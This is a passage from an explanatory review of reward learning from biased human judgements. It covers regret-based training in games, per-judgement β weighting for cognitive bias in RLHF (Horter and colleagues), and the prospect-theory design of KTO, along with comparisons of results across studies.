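| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Closer to the rule, better learned rewards | Closer to the rule, better learned rewards |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | Closer to the rule, worse learned rewards | Closer to the rule, better learned rewards |
| Teaching it in another game | 10 | Closer to the rule, better learned rewards | No closer, better learned rewards |
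| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly closer, better learned rewards | No clear change, better learned rewards |

The learned rewards in the table come from an observer that used the model people were being steered towards. The researchers judged whether those rewards were better by how often they produced nearly optimal play, and did not run a formal test.

The effect of teaching people about regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and the people taught about regret did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people given no special training already answered much as the regret model predicts.

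Rewording the question could also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, one question was meant to make people consider both what a drive earned and where it happened to end up. Instead, it significantly moved their answers towards regret, a measure of the decision that leaves out luck.

Chan and colleagues suggested asking people to demonstrate a task while planning only a few steps ahead. These experiments support part of that idea, because ten people learned an unfamiliar rule well enough to change their answers. The summed-reward rule is a kind of deliberate short-sightedness, but when people learned it in the delivery game, the observer inferred worse rewards than it did from people who hadn't learned it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of summed-reward judgements, which may not show whether the van should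 finish the trip.

People can therefore do exactly what the observer expects and still reveal less about their preferences. The experiments also had people judge drives, which is easier than driving with a fixed planning horizon, and the researchers didn't try to induce any of the usual cognitive biases.

The researchers suggest using both rules together, but leave this for future work. Judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. An observer with both kinds of judgement would know more than an observer with only one. This approach would use a known limitation in how people judge outcomes without relying on it alone.

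### How language models learn from comparisons

Comparisons are also a common way to train language models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that people's choices are as probable as possible. The language model then learns to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

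Developers usually train the reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with each answer's score as its value. Most developers fix β, often at 1, so they treat every judgement as equally reliable.

Real judgements are hard for trained models to predict. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. All of them scored below 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. We can't tell from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from bias, because noise and disagreement between people would also lower them.

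A bias causes the same problem here as in the kitchen example. Suppose a question has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and people pick the wrong one three times in four. With β = 1, the formula fits these choices if the wrong answer scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the correct one. Collecting more judgements only makes the estimate of this gap more precise. Choosing a different fixed β doesn't help either, because at β = 0.5 the gap becomes about 2.2 and still favours the wrong answer.

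### Lowering β for suspicious judgements

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues give every judgement its own β. Another language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that the answer a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model then uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With the larger of their two datasets, they used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A judgement with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets a β of 0.05. The reward model almost ignores the second judgement.

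Suppose three of four judgements on a question favour the wrong answer, each with a β of 0.05, and the fourth favours the correct answer, with a β of 0.95. The best-fitting scores still put the correct answer about 2.5 above the wrong one.

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases. One of these is the conjunction fallacy, which leads many people to think that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The larger dataset, CogBias, contributed about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and a biased one. Instead of collecting labels from people, they created three labels marking the biased answer as preferred for every label marking the correct one as preferred.

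On CogBias, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training it with β fixed at 1 reduced that to 1.8%, as one would expect when most labels are wrong, while training it with a separate β for each judgement raised it to 67.6%. On BRU, the model scored about 10% after training with a fixed β and 49.2% with the new method, although the test had only 21 questions. When the researchers increased the ratio of biased to correct CogBias labels to five to one, the model trained with the new method still scored 53.5%.

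The judge had to consider the chosen answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues used only the judge's estimate of whether a question was likely to trigger a bias, accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4%. The wrong answer still wins because this estimate lowers β equally for everyone who answers the question, including the people who avoid the bias.

The improvement is impressive, but much of it may have come from the judge instead of the labels. On CogBias, the judge could already tell which of two answers was more biased 82.2% of the time, which was more often than the trained model chose the correct answer. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most one point. Training a model directly on the judge's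 choices would have shown how much the simulated human labels added, but the researchers compared their method only with the untrained model and with fixed or random values of β.

### Throwing a bias away or using it

Lowering β protects the reward model from a bias by discarding most of what the biased person said. Chan and colleagues' argument suggests doing something else with a known bias. If an observer knows that three labels in four are reversed, it can flip them all and be right 75% of the time. Each flipped label then carries

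1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.19 bits

of information, where one bit is what a perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer provides. This is exactly as much as a label from someone who is right three times in four. Lowering β to almost zero for every label would throw nearly all of it away. Horter and colleagues avoid this by keeping the labels that their judge trusts, but they never learn from the others, because their formula can't make β negative.

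On CogBias, where every question had two options, the model trained with a fixed β answered only 1.8% correctly. An observer that knew about the bias could have reversed the model's answers and been right up to 98% of the time, without a judge. This would have worked because the researchers had made the wrong answer win the vote on every question.

Real data would also contain ordinary questions. Suppose half the questions are traps that people get wrong 75% of the time, and people get the other half right 90% of the time.

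| What the observer does | Labels used | Share of used labels that are correct | Information per label collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every label | All | 57.5% | Little, and traps teach the wrong answer |
| Flips every label | All | 42.5% | Little, and ordinary questions teach the wrong answer |
| Ignores the traps | Half | 90% | 0.27 bits |
| Flips only the traps | All | 82.5% | 0.36 bits |

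Flipping the labels only on trap questions provides about a third more information than ignoring those labels. To do this, the observer has to know which questions are traps, which way the bias pushes people, and that it misleads them more than half the time. The judge's estimate for the question is useful here, even though it was useless for setting β. Misjudging a trap also does more harm when the observer flips its labels than when the observer ignores them. If a supposed trap misleads only 40% of people, flipping turns mostly correct labels into mostly wrong ones.

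The observer could find the direction of the bias by checking some labels against known answers. If the bias reverses three labels in four, more than half of a sample of 20 will be reversed 98.6% of the time. If it reverses only 55%, more than half will be reversed only 59% of the time, so 20 labels are too few. Horter and colleagues did something similar with their judge. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which its scores pointed in the wrong direction, and then reversed those scores. They used the judge's known errors but discarded those of the simulated people.

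Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, but when people prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one, no answer key shows whether they have made a mistake or simply like flattery. Flipping their labels or lowering β would require the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Prospect theory in the training loss

An earlier method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains a language model on answers that people have only marked as good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it using prospect theory, a theory of how people misjudge outcomes that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with money gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 experiments, losses typically counted 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

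For each answer, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began. It compares r with a reference point z₀, which is roughly the average of r over the model's own answers. The value of the answer is then

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is good

λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the answer is bad

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and training tries to make this value as high as possible. Here β controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U say how much good and bad answers matter, so a loss-averse person would have a larger λ_U.

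By default, however, both weights are 1, which leaves out loss aversion. This can cause confusion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, explains KTO by saying that people feel losses more strongly, then lists equal default weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version in which bad answers counted twice as much as good ones, close to the human ratio. Its score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on varied reasoning tasks and from 53.5 to 47.0 on school mathematics problems. They found that giving good answers equal or slightly greater total weight usually worked best.

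In the original experiments, KTO still matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model without a separate reward model. One reason may be that KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly conflict with what the model has learned. If β(r − z₀) is −5 for an answer marked as good, the label has about 1/38 of the influence it would have at zero. With DPO's curve, it would have about twice its influence at zero. KTO therefore tends to ignore mislabelled answers, but also correctly labelled ones that are hard to learn. Like lowering β, this discards suspicious judgements rather than using a known bias to interpret them.

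Later results are mixed. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods under the same conditions on mathematics problems. KTO scored 51.2% and DPO 49.1% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but KTO scored 80.2% and DPO 83.9% on a 7-billion-parameter model. Li concluded that the choice of loss function generally makes a difference of only about one percentage point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as potentially effective, but notes that it has an extra setting to tune and that training treats part of the stated loss as fixed, which could prevent convergence. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) reports that KTO training was unstable and suggests that the reference point may be the cause.

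In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom helped design KTO, also accounted for people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Their method limits how far each word's probability can affect training and regularly updates the model used for comparison. With good existing data, it matched methods that need fresh answers throughout training. Most of the gain came from the regular updates, which could help for reasons unrelated to human perception. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory isn't guaranteed to apply to text, and Ethayarajh and colleagues had already said that people almost certainly value text differently from money.

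These experiments test whether a loss function produces better answers, not whether it recovers what people want. Li's training data also came from a model rather than from human judgements. KTO is designed to produce answers that a person with certain biases would value highly, whereas Chan and colleagues' observer uses a bias to work out what the person values and could then help them avoid the mistake it causes.

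### Which steps have human evidence

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A better behavioural model predicts choices better | Knox and colleagues; driving and response-time experiments | Gains are often modest |
| A better behavioural model leads to better inferred rewards | Knox and colleagues; Hong and colleagues; Ghosal and colleagues | Researchers assigned the goals |
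| People can learn to judge as the observer expects | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Small groups, and learned rewards did not always improve |
| Allowing for biased labels improves a language model | Simulated labels only in Horter and colleagues | The judge may supply most of the improvement |
| A known bias reveals more than rational choice | Simulations and proofs only in Chan and colleagues | The observer had an exact model of the bias |

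The delivery game could provide the comparison missing from the last row. Researchers could give each person one of several sets of dollar values and hide the choice from the observer. They could ask some people to plan as well as they can and others to look only three moves ahead. Since people may not follow these instructions exactly, the researchers would first estimate how each group actually plans, using games where the observer knows the values. They could then see which group's driving leads the observer to give a higher probability to the correct set.
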